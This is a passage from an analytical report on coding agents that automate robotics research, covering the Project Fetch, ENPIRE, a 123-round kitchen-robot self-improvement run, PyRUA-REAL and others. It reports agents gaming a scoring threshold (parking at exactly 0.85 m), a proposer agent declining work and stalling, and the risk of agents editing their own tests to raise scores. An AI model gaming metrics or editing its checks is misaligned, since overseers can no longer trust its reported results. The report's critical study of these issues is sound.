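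Both versions of the program run without an error message. The right value of K depends on the delay and on how a particular ball rolls on a particular floor, and the programmer has to push the ball to find it. An ordinary coding error is easier to correct because it usually recurs whenever the program gets the same input, the computer often reports where it happened, and testing a repair takes seconds. A bad push goes differently each time, and somebody has to put the ball back before the next attempt.

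Other mistakes during the first experiment also came from the physical surroundings. The Claude team told its robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. An organizer had to grab the robot and switch it off. The Claude team also trained its software to recognize a green ball, but the detection stopped working when someone put the ball on the green artificial grass.

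An Anthropic researcher with more robotics experience did program the robot to fetch autonomously. Ilie and colleagues think that current Claude models very likely could too, given more time and a better harness (the software that gives a model its tools and tests). That is plausible given the results of SimEX, which learned to fold towels and scan barcodes from five real trials per task. But Opus 4.7 had not yet shown that it could program autonomous fetching as quickly and reliably as the rest of the job.

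### Steering a robot and driving its joints

In Project Fetch, software that came with the robot also handled the hardest part of walking, which is working out how each leg should move. The teams and Opus 4.7 could send it a command such as "forward at one metre per second".

In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when language models do more of the control themselves. They tried twelve models on several simulated robots, and some of those models on a real Unitree Go2, the robot used in Project Fetch. Driving a legged robot's joints directly takes about 83 commands a second, but the models produced one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, so the team paused the simulator while a model generated each command.

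A model can avoid the delay by writing a controller that runs without the model. Three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, wrote controllers that kept a simulated Go2 balanced for nearly two seconds, about as long as the test required. But no model got a simulated humanoid to stand up from the floor.

Newer models outperformed older ones mainly by learning from failed attempts. On simple control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum, their first tries were mostly no better than those of older models, but their later tries were much better. This favours work in a simulator, because Berman and colleagues had to run trials on the real Go2 one after another and so could not run many.

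In tests on the real robot, models also misjudged their surroundings badly. No model managed to steer the Go2 through one lap of the office corridors using its camera. Some missed an opening as the robot walked past it, and others turned too far and went the wrong way. In one run, Opus 4.6 recognized a small trash can, judged that it was out of the way, and walked the robot into it. One of the robot's legs caught on the can and dragged it for a couple of metres.

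Better software can prevent some of these failures. In simulated tests with a robot arm, Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could place on the image from the gripper's camera to find out what was at that point and how far away it was. This raised Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks from 6% to 32%.

### How much the speed-up shows

Two teams on one day and three trials of a model are a very small sample. Ilie and colleagues call Claude "quite reliable" on the tasks it can do, but three successes in three trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The difference in speed is too large to be due to chance, but a larger sample could easily change the estimate of its size.

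The human teams were also a weak comparison, because an experienced roboticist would have known how to connect to the robot. If an expert had been five times as fast as the team with Opus 4.1, the four shared tasks would have taken 36 minutes, and Opus 4.7 would still have been nearly four times as fast. The 361 minutes taken by the team without AI is a less useful baseline, because its members normally used Claude every day. Anthropic accepts that the gap would probably be narrower among people less used to AI.

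Anthropic tested its own model on its own staff and chose which model to report. Ilie and colleagues say they used Opus 4.7 because their setup did not allow a fair comparison with Mythos Preview, a more advanced model.

*Project Pilot*, a later drone test by Anthropic and Andon Labs, deals with several of these problems. Andon Labs, an outside company, ran the evaluation and did not give Anthropic access to the benchmark. The task was to find a particular person in an office and follow them. For comparison, Andon's staff wrote a solution with the help of coding agents, which set a much higher standard than novices working without AI. Andon split the task into five parts and reproduced each in software so that it could run them many times.

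The best of 15 models, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat the human-and-AI solution on four of the five parts in its best runs, but on only three on average. It did worst at building a 3D model of the office from video. On the real drone, it followed a person more closely than Andon's own solution did, but it also flew the drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway because its 3D model was wrong. A current model can therefore match competent people on most parts of such a job and still fail at the job as a whole.

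The Go2 is also easier to connect to than many robots researchers work with. It was new to the teams, but there is plenty of information about it online, and some of that may have been in Opus 4.7's training data. A newly built prototype has no such information online. Nobody changed the robot's hardware in either phase, and Anthropic distinguishes controlling existing hardware from designing, building and improving new hardware.

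### Progress without robotics training

These objections do not explain why the models improved so much. In August 2025 Anthropic's best model could not connect to the robot by itself, and by June 2026 a newer one had completed five tasks in 12 minutes. Ilie and colleagues attribute the change to "much more general scaling" rather than a concerted effort to make the models better at robotics. Forlini's (2026) report in Fortune is consistent with this, since it describes the Model Hardware Standard, released two months after the second test, as Anthropic's first move into physical AI.

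If general progress is enough, the software part of robotics research will get faster with each new model, even if the model's developers ignore robots. The benefit could also spread quickly. In *Robot-Use Agents*, MIT researcher Isola (2026) points out that a language model running in a data centre could operate any robot with an internet connection, without new motors, sensors or onboard computers. He thinks newer models are starting to overcome the old objections to this, but says they still respond slowly, may be less reliable, and perform far worse than controllers built for a particular robot.

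The evidence for general progress is strong for connecting to robots and writing code, but weaker for precise control. In tests by Berman and colleagues, newer models improved most consistently when they gave high-level commands to an existing controller, and less consistently when they drove the joints. Even high-level control improved unevenly. Opus 4.7 scored 24 percentage points higher than Opus 4.6 at noticing and correcting an incomplete turn, a skill closely related to the one needed to fetch the ball. But it scored only 3% at finding a way around invisible walls, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

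Policies trained specifically to control robots also still have a clear advantage in handling objects. Berman and colleagues had language models supervise a policy trained to control a robot arm, and every model made the policy less successful on familiar tasks than it was alone. On three new tasks that the policy could not do alone, some of the newer models helped it succeed occasionally. A language model may therefore be most useful for training and correcting such policies, as the agents in ENPIRE do through many trials on real robots.

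## ENPIRE: AI agents run robot-learning experiments on eight real machines

In Project Fetch, someone had to put the beach ball back before each attempt, and in SimEX a person reset the scene by hand. In June 2026, a team from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley published *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a system in which coding agents take over this work. The agents wrote software to reset and score trials on real robots, then used it to improve the robots' policies for hours without human help.

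Xiao and colleagues argue that robotics has lacked the repeatable feedback loop that software researchers take for granted. They call this loop "the missing abstraction to automate robotics research". It has four steps: reset the scene, run the policy, verify the outcome and refine the policy. Earlier systems such as Eureka and DrEureka repeated these steps only in simulation, where trials required few resources. Older "robot scientists" ran biology and chemistry experiments on real equipment, but they could not write new tools.

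ENPIRE has eight identical stations. Each has two robot arms with simple two-fingered grippers, three or four cameras, and a workstation with one graphics processor. One coding agent runs each station. The main tasks are:

- Push-T, in which the robot slides a T-shaped block into a target position and orientation without picking it up;
- pin insertion, in which it plugs pins into the holes of a pin box;
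- GPU insertion, in which it seats a graphics card in a narrow socket on a motherboard;
- zip-tie cutting, in which it picks up a pair of scissors and cuts off the tail of a zip tie.

### Stage one: a task that resets and scores itself

For pin insertion, the agent started from a short task description. The reward was to be 1 if the pin was fully inserted and held in place, and 0 otherwise, and the robot was to begin each trial holding a pin above a hole. From this description, the agent had to write software for safety, verification and resets. People assessed the results and had the agent make corrections.

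The safety software limits where and how the arms may move. If a policy breaks a limit, the trial counts as a failure and a reset begins. The grippers also have a force cap, so a pin that misses its hole makes the robot stall instead of breaking something, which is important when nobody is watching the eight robots.

The agent combined three measurements to verify a trial. Camera images show whether the tip of the pin lines up with the hole, the gripper's height shows how deep the pin has gone, and the motors' torque gives an estimate of the contact force. The combination is more reliable than any one measurement. A pin resting on the rim of a hole can look aligned from above, but the gripper will be too high. If the gripper has dropped the pin, it can still reach the right height, but it will not meet the resistance of a pin in a hole.

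Zip ties needed a different check. People recorded a few minutes of labelled successes and failures, and specified how accurate and how fast the scoring had to be. The agent could study the failures, but it could not train on the test recordings or change how its accuracy was calculated. It settled on a rule that two camera views must both show the strap passing through the head of the tie. The calculation took less than 150 milliseconds, fast enough to score the robot while it moves.

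Early in training, when real successes are rare, the bigger scoring problem is failures that the software wrongly passes. If a policy succeeds in 5% of trials and the software passes 5% of the failures, 1,000 trials will produce 50 real successes and about 48 false ones, so almost half of the "successes" the policy learns from will be failures. Later, missed successes are the bigger problem. If the software recognizes only 98% of real successes, even a perfect policy has a 36% chance of being credited with 50 successes in a row.

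The software can also measure the wrong thing accurately. In *RESET*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had coding agents practise eight tasks in simulations built from recordings of the real tasks. One task required a carton to end up upright, but a loosely worded success criterion gave 100% to a program that knocked it flat. A person therefore checked each task's criterion once, which led to a change in one of the eight. Such a check is quick, but without it an agent could have spent all its practice time improving at the wrong behaviour.

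The agents built the resets from existing tools that find a named object in an image, track its position and orientation, and plan arm movements that avoid collisions. After a GPU trial, the reset program locates the motherboard and the slot, grips the card, checks the torque to confirm its hold, pulls the card out and parks it for the next attempt. The program can detect failed steps and repeat them.

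A reset can set the robot up partway through a task. In pin insertion, ordinary code picks up a pin and holds it over the hole, and the policy under training takes over from there. This saves robot time because each trial goes straight to the part that is hard to learn. However, the policy learns only that short part of the task, and the robot depends on the ordinary code for the rest.

These tasks are easy to undo, because the pins and the graphics card can be taken out again and the robot can push the T-shaped block away from its target. Many useful tasks are harder to undo. To practise washing a cup, a robot would need to make the cup dirty again, and a cut zip tie has to be replaced. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 463*, points out that how hard a task such a system can take on depends on how well people can automate the scoring and resets. Better AI should ease this limit, because it could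 write better reset programs, but some resets will always use up materials.

The reset and scoring functions are fixed after stage one. Agents can call them in stage two but cannot edit them, so they cannot raise their scores by making the test easier. Xiao and colleagues describe the human effort as needed only once per task and spread over all the robots and experiments that follow. Hu and colleagues, who include one of ENPIRE's senior researchers, emphasize the effort more, writing that ENPIRE depends on "carefully engineered" resets, verification and safety monitoring to sustain its long sequences of trials. Both descriptions are accurate, because the effort is small for a laboratory that spends a month on one task but large for one that wants to try a new task every day.

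### Stage two: the search for a better policy

In stage two, each agent had instructions to reach a 100% success rate over 50 consecutive trials. The agents had unrestricted internet access and could run commands without asking for permission. They could read papers, form a hypothesis, edit the training code, run trials, and then review the videos and logs to decide what to try next.

They could also choose the learning method. One option was to write control rules directly as code. Another was behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded movements, and a third was reinforcement learning. The agents often combined the last two. In its usual form, the combination trains policy π to minimize

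L(π) = L_RL(π) + α × E[ ‖π(o) − a‖² ].

Reinforcement learning tries to minimize L_RL, which is lower for policies that earn more reward. In the second term, o is what the robot sensed at some moment of a demonstration and a is the movement it made then. The term is large when the policy would have moved differently. The weight α determines how closely the policy has to follow the demonstrations, which keeps it from losing a roughly correct movement while training tries out improvements.

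One team's published log lists 86 ideas for pin insertion over about three hours. The most valuable change to the method was adding the behaviour-cloning term, which raised the team's average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. Mixing demonstrations into reinforcement learning added 3.8 points, and a correction for the robot's controller added 1.3. Halving the batch size, the number of recorded steps used for each training update, added 0.9, and adjusting α added 0.4.

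A competent robotics engineer might have tried any of these changes. The agents' advantage was trying so many so quickly. But the smallest gains are probably too small to distinguish from luck. By the formula in the first section, confirming an improvement from 98% to 99% takes about 2,300 trials of each policy. If each of the eight robots ran one trial a minute for three hours without a break, together they would complete 1,440 trials, or about 17 for each of the 86 ideas.

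Another version of the same timeline, on the project page for NVIDIA's *ENPIRE*, also supports this suspicion. The largest gain there, 12.5 points, is labeled "Re-evaluate". If the label means that agents tested a policy again and got a higher score, the biggest jump of the run came from repeating the measurement, not from a better method.

The agents shared their work through Git, the standard system for recording and merging changes to code. Each agent kept its own branch, a separate line of edits, and could copy individual changes from the others. No central server coordinated them, so if one station failed, the rest could continue. The prompt required every agent to watch the other branches and publish its own changes, so Xiao and colleagues overstate slightly when they say that agents copied successful recipes from one another "spontaneously".

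After the pin experiments, the agents wrote a summary of what they had learned. Agents given the summary then reached a high success rate at GPU insertion without any of the earlier data or trained policies. This kind of learning is useful, but a few hours of experiments can't show whether such gains accumulate over weeks.

Xiao and colleagues also report that the agents reached 100% on pin insertion faster than a leading method that keeps a person involved in training. Several of the same researchers had developed that method, and they gave the agents its reinforcement-learning code as a starting point. So the agents adapted and tuned a good existing method faster than people had used it, but nobody tested whether they could have developed one themselves.

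### What the 99% success rate measures

The main result is a 99% success rate on difficult tasks, but a robot can try up to eight times before a trial counts as a failure. According to a note in *Enpire*, a copy of the project page, the robot gets up to eight tries at each subtask within one continuous run. It sees the result of each failed try before making the next.

Suppose first that the tries are independent, and that each succeeds with probability r. Then the chance of at least one success in eight is

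1 − (1 − r)^8.

This reaches 99% when r is about 44%, so a robot that got the pin in on fewer than half of its first attempts could achieve the published figure.

The note objects to this reading of the number, arguing that retries help only a policy that can recover from its mistakes and that one with a 13% success rate would stay near 13%. If the eight tries were independent, it would reach 67%. The argument is correct for failures with a lasting cause. If the robot has misjudged where the hole is, it will probably miss in the same place eight times. But many failures in contact tasks come from chance, such as a pin turning slightly in the gripper, and then another try helps even if the policy has learned nothing from the last one. Without the first-attempt rates, nobody can tell how much of the 99% comes from recovery and how much from luck.

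Recovery is still worth measuring. A person assembling a computer also misses the slot sometimes and tries again, and a household robot that needs three tries to hang up a cup may be good enough. In a factory that makes one product every 40 seconds, extra tries reduce output. They also matter when a failed try damages the part.

The requirement for pin insertion, 50 successes in a row, gives somewhat less certainty than it seems to. A perfect score in 50 trials chosen in advance is compatible with a true success rate as low as 93%. An agent that keeps running trials until it gets such a streak has many chances. The expected number of trials before n successes in a row, for a policy with success rate p, is

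(1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) × pⁿ).

With p at 95% and n at 50, that is about 240 trials. A policy that fails once in twenty trials would therefore meet the requirement fairly soon if the agent kept running it. A fresh set of trials after training would avoid this problem and wouldn't take a robot station long.

### Push-T in simulation and on real robots

Xiao and colleagues compared three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. On Push-T, the agents had to write the control rules as code. All three solved the task in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95% success in about two hours, and Kimi Code took about twice as long. Two of the three agents failed on the real robots.

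The simulated block responds the same way each time, so an agent can compare two programs with few trials. On a real table, friction varies from place to place, between robots, and over time. After the failures on real robots, Xiao and colleagues encouraged the agents to combine hand-written rules with trained neural networks in later tasks.

The failures also suggest that robotics research needs more than a closed physical loop. The two unsuccessful agents had working resets and scoring but still could not solve the task. Better models would probably fail less often; in SimEX, replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra improved the results. But three agents on one task are too few to estimate how often current models would fail.

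The choice of harness also matters. According to The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents*, Codex performed best in most cases. It was also the fastest combination Xiao and colleagues tested on an easier version of Push-T, but Opus 4.7 in the Codex harness was slower than either product with its own model.

The researchers also varied how Codex could use the camera images. It first succeeded after 55 minutes when it could look at them directly, and after 99 minutes when it had a separate program that described the images and answered questions about them. Without either, it took 72 minutes, because it worked from the logs and could write its own code to analyse the images. The repeated calls to the describing program apparently took more time than they saved.

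### What seven more robots added

ENPIRE is one of the few papers to measure how much faster research gets when a laboratory adds robots. Xiao and colleagues gave each robot its own agent and recorded how long the team of agents took to reach the same result. The first two rows of the table are their figures, and the other rows are derived from them.

| | Push-T | Pin insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Time with one robot | about 5 hours | more than 1.5 hours |
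| Time with eight robots | about 2 hours | about 40 minutes |
| Speed-up | 2.5 times | at least 2.25 times |
| Robot-hours with one robot | 5 | more than 1.5 |
| Robot-hours with eight robots | 16 | 5.3 |

On Push-T, eight times as many robots made the research 2.5 times as fast, so each robot contributed less than a third of what the first one did alone. Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of where this would lead. If s is the share of the work that additional robots do not accelerate, then

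s + (1 − s) / 8 = 2 / 5,

which gives s ≈ 0.31. Even an unlimited number of robots could then speed up the research by no more than 1 / 0.31, or about 3.2 times, and the five-hour task would never take less than about an hour and a half. The same calculation for pin insertion gives a share of at most 37% and a ceiling of at least 2.7.

The speedup ceiling is an illustrative fit to two rounded numbers, not a measured limit. If the true times on Push-T were 4.5 and 2.25 hours, the ceiling would be 2.3 times, and if they were 5.5 and 1.75 hours, it would be 4.5 times. The times also vary between runs. The log with 86 ideas covers about three hours of pin insertion by a team of agents, compared with 40 minutes in the table.

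Amdahl's law also assumes that the workers divide up a fixed job, but ENPIRE's agents search for ideas. Eight agents may all try the same thing, which wastes robot time, or one of them may find a method that a single agent would have missed. Clark notes that the larger teams sometimes reached a higher final score, rather than only reaching the same score sooner.

Xiao and colleagues measured robot utilization, the fraction of research time in which a robot is running an experiment. It was below 100% for every agent they tested, because the robots stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code, fixed errors or waited for the language model to respond. Utilization was lower still in larger teams, whose agents spent more of their time summarizing one another's work.

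Much of this delay is therefore in the software, and a faster AI would reduce it. If the whole 31% is thinking, coding and training, and a better AI with more computing power did it ten times faster, eight robots would finish the five-hour task in about 35 minutes. ENPIRE trained each policy on its station's one graphics processor, so a laboratory with a large computing cluster could also shorten the training. A simpler improvement would be to let the robot test one idea while the agent writes the next.

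But some of the 31% may be time an agent spends waiting for one experiment's result before choosing the next, which faster thinking would not shorten. The published figures do not separate this waiting from thinking time, so it is unclear whether eight robots would be enough for a much faster AI or whether it would soon be waiting for all of them.

Larger teams also use more computing. Language models read and write text in small units called tokens, and developers usually pay for each one. Token use per minute grew roughly in line with the number of agents up to four, then rose more steeply at eight. Eight agents used more than eight times as many tokens per minute as one agent but finished only a little more than twice as fast, so each successful policy for pin insertion took at least three times as many tokens. This might not matter to an AI with as much computing power as it could use,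 but a laboratory with a budget might prefer four robots, or two separate projects with four each.

### How much of the research the agents did

Xiao and colleagues describe stage two as fully autonomous, which is fair for the research on policies. That research included reading papers, choosing ideas, changing the training code, running trials and deciding what to keep. But people had done a lot of work before stage two began, as the following table shows.

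| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Robots, cameras, computers and basic arm control | People |
| Choice of tasks, goals and initial training code | People |
| Safety limits, resets and scoring | Agents, with feedback and labelled recordings from people |
| Ideas, changes to the code and choice of experiments | Agents |
| Running, resetting and scoring trials | Agents |

People may also have done more to keep the stations running than the word "unattended" suggests. The paper's acknowledgements thank five people for operating the fleet, without specifying their tasks.

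Even so, the agents took over much of the work that keeps researchers tied to a robot. A graduate student training a policy may spend whole afternoons putting pins back in a box and writing down which attempts failed. With ENPIRE, the robots could do this overnight. General-purpose coding agents, using known learning methods and ordinary robot arms, made rapid progress once resets and scoring were automatic. This is the strongest evidence that the lack of physical feedback loops had been holding such agents back. Clark is more cautious and calls such results "suggestive at best". That fits the narrow range of tasks but undersells the automation, which worked on real robots.

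Most of the loop may not have to run on a physical robot, however. Sun and colleagues object that ENPIRE's approach puts hours of wear on a robot, needs custom resets, and ties verification to a particular robot. They start instead from one recorded demonstration of a task. An agent reconstructs the scene in a simulator, and the system replays the recorded movements there to check that they produce roughly the same result. Agents then practise in the simulator, and the finished program runs on the real robot without changes.

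Their programs succeeded in 97% of simulated trials on the robot that had supplied the demonstrations, and in 80% of 280 real trials across four different robots. The tasks differ from ENPIRE's, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better, but they are consistent with SimEX's results. If a simulator is good enough for the task, agents can avoid most of the robot time that ENPIRE needs. ENPIRE's approach remains valuable for tasks that simulators model badly.

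Neither system does research on the hardware itself. ENPIRE's agents improved policies for arms, grippers and cameras that stayed the same. If a pin kept slipping, an agent could try a tighter grip or a different angle, but it could not change the gripper's fingertips.

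## The 123-round experiment: whether a robot's improvements add up

ENPIRE's agents worked on one task at a time, for a few hours. A robot that improves itself would have to keep improving for weeks, and each improvement would have to leave it better prepared for the next. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026), a September report from the National University of Singapore, describes an attempt at this. Coding agents rewrote the skills of a simulated kitchen robot for 123 rounds over several weeks. The agents invented a useful skill for finding hidden objects, but the robot never completed its main task.

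### Three agents and a fridge

The robot has an arm on a wheeled base, with cameras on its head and wrist. Its main task was to clear anything off the top shelf of a fridge, then move mustard and mayonnaise there from the counter. This takes about fifteen steps, and the condiments start outside the robot's view. Later in the run, the robot also had the easier tasks of moving items from the counter to a cabinet and to a sink.

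Three agents shared the work. The orchestrator wrote the task program, which calls the robot's skills in order. The proposer studied records of failures, including camera images from the start and end of each failed step, and rewrote the skills. The research agent found and installed outside models, such as one that suggests grasps. All three ran on GPT-5.6 Sol until round 75 and on GPT-6 Astra after that. People could not write skills or task programs, but they could repair the harness, which here included the scoring, the acceptance tests, the agents' memory and the description of the robot's motors.

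A rewritten skill had to pass several tests before the robot used it. The system replayed the recorded failure to check that the new version fixed it. Then it compared the old and new versions in fresh scenes and on a fourth task that the proposer never saw. People later added tests on hidden recordings of other failures and on other skills that the change might affect.

The agents' best work came early. Their instructions didn't mention that the condiments start out of view. At first, the robot's vision code picked out similar-looking objects with high confidence, and the proposer tried to rank those objects better. After people corrected the scoring software so that it reported when no camera could see the target, the proposer requested a model that chooses where to look next. It found that the planner it received treated the robot's own starting position as an obstacle, and asked for a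 fix. It then wrote a skill for looking around, and by round 16 the robot searched when it couldn't see its target. The log still lists out-of-view failures among the problems in many later rounds, including the last, so Wang's claim that they disappeared after this is too strong.

Over the whole run, the agents attempted 847 improvements, and 57 changes passed the tests. The robot failed the fridge task in all 486 completed attempts and the cabinet task in all 256. It succeeded at the sink task in 14 of 230, but in nine of those the program had failed at an earlier step. Often the gripper had opened in the wrong place and the object happened to fall into the sink. In about the last twenty rounds, the robot failed to find the top shelf in three of the four fridge scenes and failed to grasp the object in the fourth.

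### How fifteen steps multiply

A chain of steps can fail often even if each step is fairly reliable. Let p_j be the probability that step j succeeds when all the earlier steps have succeeded. The success rate of a task with m steps is then

S = p_1 × p_2 × … × p_m.

If a task has fifteen steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the success rate of the whole task, S, is 0.95^15, or 46%. At 99% per step, S is 86%. Allowing one more independent try at each 95% step raises that step's success rate to 99.75% and S to 96%.

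Failures at the early steps also limit what the agents can learn about the later ones. In 224 attempts at the fridge task from round 66 onwards, 57% failed at the first step. Only about six attempts got through four steps, and about two got through five, so the agents had plenty of evidence about finding things and almost none about placing a bottle on a shelf. Of the 57 accepted changes, 51 were to perception.

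A made-up example shows how this hides a good repair. Suppose step 1 succeeds 40% of the time, step 6 succeeds 50% of the time, and each of the other thirteen steps succeeds 80% of the time. Only 16 attempts in 100 reach step 6. If an agent raises step 6's success rate from 50% to 90%, the success rate of the whole task rises from 1.1% to 2.0%. By the formula in the first section, confirming that difference would take about 3,070 attempts with each version. If the test could start at step 6, about 20 attempts with each version would be enough.

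In round 118, a revised grasping skill beat the old version in new scenes, including one from the hidden task, and beat it again when the system repeated the comparison. The robot then failed all of its next 60 attempts at the three tasks.

Wang suggests starting some tests partway through a task. A simulator can do this by loading a saved state. With a physical robot, someone or something has to arrange the scene, as ENPIRE's reset program did for pin insertion. This gets harder as the task gets longer. To practise closing a full fridge, for example, a robot needs a full fridge each time.

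### Three conditions for a useful change

According to Wang, a change makes the robot better at its task only if the agent gets a correct description of the failure, the agent is allowed to change what needs repair, and the test can detect the gain. Software usually meets all three conditions, but each failed at some point in the fridge experiment.

The description was misleading for many failed grasps. When the arm stopped short of an object, the scoring software correctly reported "no grasp contact", but the proposer then tried to improve the grasp, although the fault lay in the arm's movement. A separate project, *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), measured how much the description matters. In four simulated tasks, a coding agent wrote a program and revised it five times. When the agent learned only whether and how each trial ended and how long it took, the final programs succeeded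 in 15.3% of tests. When it also got full video and a record of the joint movements, they succeeded in 54.2%. The experiment had only one development session for each task and type of feedback, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but its direction supports the condition.

The robot had trouble finding the top shelf, and the proposer could not properly fix this by editing code. One of the robot's vision models could find shelves but could not tell which was the top one. Another accepted the phrase "top shelf" but marked areas that covered several shelves. The proposer tried to compensate with rules about edges and recesses, and the skill for finding shelves grew to 3,056 lines and 33 adjustable thresholds. In 27 attempts to repair one version of the problem, the new code worked every time in one recorded scene and never in the other. A small, freely available vision-language model found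 the top shelf in all four images that people tried, in about a second each.

Wang concludes that the agents rarely held the robot back, since they had no way to switch to a different kind of model. This is only partly convincing. The research agent could install models, but the proposer kept asking for repairs to the old one until a person suggested a vision-language model. A better researcher might have suggested it first. The harness also contributed to the failure, because it lost many of the proposer's requests, and when the research agent eventually installed suitable models, no skill called them.

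The tests often failed to distinguish better skills from worse ones. The system sometimes reran the old and new versions of a skill after they gave different results in a fresh scene, and in 16 of 36 cases the difference did not recur. The replay test required a change to fix 60% of the recorded failures, but there were usually only one or two recordings, so a change that fixed one of two always failed. Yet in rounds 40 to 65, 22 changes passed even though they had made no difference in the fresh scenes.

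### Two repairs to the harness for each accepted change

People made 113 repairs to the harness during the run, about two for every change the tests accepted. Some of the errors they corrected were small, but the agents built on them. For example, the scoring software counted an object as reachable if it was within 0.85 metres of the base of the arm. The proposer wrote a skill that parked the robot almost exactly at that distance, and in 276 recorded successes the distance was within a millimetre of the limit. The arm often couldn't complete the grasp from there.

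The description of the robot was also wrong. It left out the lift that raises the torso, which the robot needed to reach the top shelf, and the proposer reported missing information 34 times. The wheeled base moved 23 times as far per step as the description stated. An engineer with a physical robot would probably have noticed both errors within a day by pressing the controls and watching.

Errors in the agents' memory lasted longer. In 88 cases, the system treated a request for a new model as new robot code, tested it, found that it didn't move the robot and recorded a failed attempt. The proposer later read in its history that it had already made the request, and 15 times it declined to work on the problem for that reason. The wording of the instructions also mattered. After a warning about repairs that work only in one scene, the proposer made no edits in eight attempts over two rounds.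 It made edits in 11 of 12 attempts once people had changed one paragraph of the instructions.

More capable agents could probably take over many of these repairs. When the proposer declined to change a skill, its explanation often described a real bug in the harness. But an agent that can edit its own tests can also make them easier, which ENPIRE's rules prevented. As a partial safeguard, Wang proposes replaying old decisions under the edited test and looking at which ones change. A person or an independent system would still have to judge whether the new decisions are better.

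The fridge experiment was a single run in one simulated kitchen, without a comparison group. The harness, the language model and the outside models all changed during the run, so nobody can tell how much each problem contributed, or whether another agent would have succeeded. The run also made little use of a simulator's ability to generate experience. It included 993 full task attempts (not counting the tests of proposed changes), and the system reused four starting scenes for each task. From round 90 to round 102, the fridge and cabinet attempts ended the same way every time, so the agents kept studying the same failures.

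Still, the experiment shows that feedback and evaluation can hold up automated robotics research for weeks, even when physical trials cause no delay. No parts broke or had to be shipped, and nobody had to put objects back in place between trials.

### Two projects with lasting improvements

PyRUA-REAL, published in November 2026, had better results on physical robots. It gives two robot arms at a table eight tasks, including stacking blocks, playing tic-tac-toe, folding a towel and plugging in an Ethernet cable. A researcher agent chooses the approach and decides when to abandon it, while an engineer agent writes code and runs trials. The agents save facts about the robot, a record of what they have tried, and reusable working code. The finished program controls the robot without a language model.

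This division of work addresses one of the problems in the fridge experiment. If the engineer's repairs stop helping, the researcher can look for a different approach instead of requesting another small repair. Wang and colleagues describe three physical tasks in which the first trial after such a change succeeded, although more practice might have led to success anyway. The agents also found errors in their own measurements. During a tic-tac-toe task, the software rejected a correctly placed ring because it had merged two touching rings into one object. The engineer looked at the image, corrected the detector and got the right answer from the same image, without moving the robot.

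The main result is an average success rate of 91.1% over the eight tasks. This average pools trials of many successive versions of each program, so it doesn't measure how reliable the finished programs are. It also seems to include trials in which a language model helped. The Ethernet program failed all four trials when it ran alone, and if that task counted as 0%, the other seven would have to average 104%, which is impossible. With GPT-6 Astra making decisions between movements, the robot plugged in the Ethernet cable in 10 of 17 trials.

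The evidence of improvement is more persuasive. Between two stages of the block-stacking work, the success rate for complete cycles rose from 88.7% to 98.7%, and the median cycle time fell from 285 to 156 seconds over the whole development. In a separate test on eight new tasks, programs that agents wrote with access to a library of earlier skills succeeded 40.0% of the time, compared with 21.3% without it. The library helped with five of the tasks but not the other three.

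The AI agents' work between trials added to the delay from robot time. The time to first success ranged from 1.5 hours for putting blocks in a bowl to 45 hours for pushing a T-shaped block to a target. For part of the project, a third agent had to approve each program before the robot ran it. The median time from one result to the next physical trial was 16.9 minutes with this reviewer and 3.4 minutes without it. A faster AI would shorten both intervals. People also helped sometimes, for instance by suggesting a vision model that the agents had overlooked.

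Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, an October paper, built up a much larger shared library, but only in simulation. The title compares the robot and its surroundings to the tape of a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that follows fixed rules to read and write symbols on a tape. The robot's program measures the positions of objects from camera images, stores them as ordinary variables and calculates each movement from them. Coding agents running Claude Opus 5.5 wrote all of the code. The finished programs succeeded in 70.24% of trials on RoboDojo, a benchmark with 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, while the best earlier system in the paper's comparison reached 31.4%. (PyRUA-REAL later reported 84.4% on the same benchmark, but its text and its results table disagree about the scores for each type of task.)

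The acceptance rule is stricter than most of those in the fridge experiment. If J(θ) is the number of successes with the current code θ, and Δ is a proposed change, the system accepts the change only if

J(θ + Δ) ≥ J(θ) + ε.

The margin ε is four successes, because repeated runs of the same program differed by one to three. New options in shared functions are off by default, so adding one for a new task doesn't alter the old tasks. This seems to have worked. Among old tasks whose own code stayed the same, the average success rate was 78.4% before the agents extended the library and 79.9% afterwards. The library also supplied 83% of the code that new tasks ran. For example, a program for sweeping blocks used a sliding function that the agents had written for the T-shaped block.

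Unlike the fridge experiment, this project used a benchmark that supplies exact camera settings and object shapes and automatically checks whether a task has succeeded. Measuring the scene accurately was still a problem. The same programs succeeded in 63% of trials with positions measured from images and in 83% with the true positions from the simulator. They also succeeded less often on long tasks, with a rate of about 78% on tasks with a limit of up to 800 control steps and 52% on longer ones. Success would fall this way if the success rates of a task's steps multiply, though the longer tasks may also be harder in other ways.

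Hu and colleagues claim that their system's abilities grow exponentially as the library gets larger. Their graph of this is schematic and doesn't plot measurements. New tasks reached an average success rate of 47% within 15 hours, but nobody has shown that the tenth new task takes less time than the first.

Neither project fully separates the benefit of building on earlier work from the benefit of trying many times. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in simulation. A coding agent either repaired its previous program or wrote a new one from scratch, and repair gave the better program in all eight experiments. Most of the advantage came from starting with the old program, and less from the extra feedback about its failures. But when the comparison allowed for picking the best of several new programs, repair won in only five of the eight. Some of the apparent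 learning may therefore come from picking the best of many attempts. On three of the seven tasks, no program met the required standard of 95% success with no safety stops, despite 18 campaigns of attempts.

### What counts as recursive

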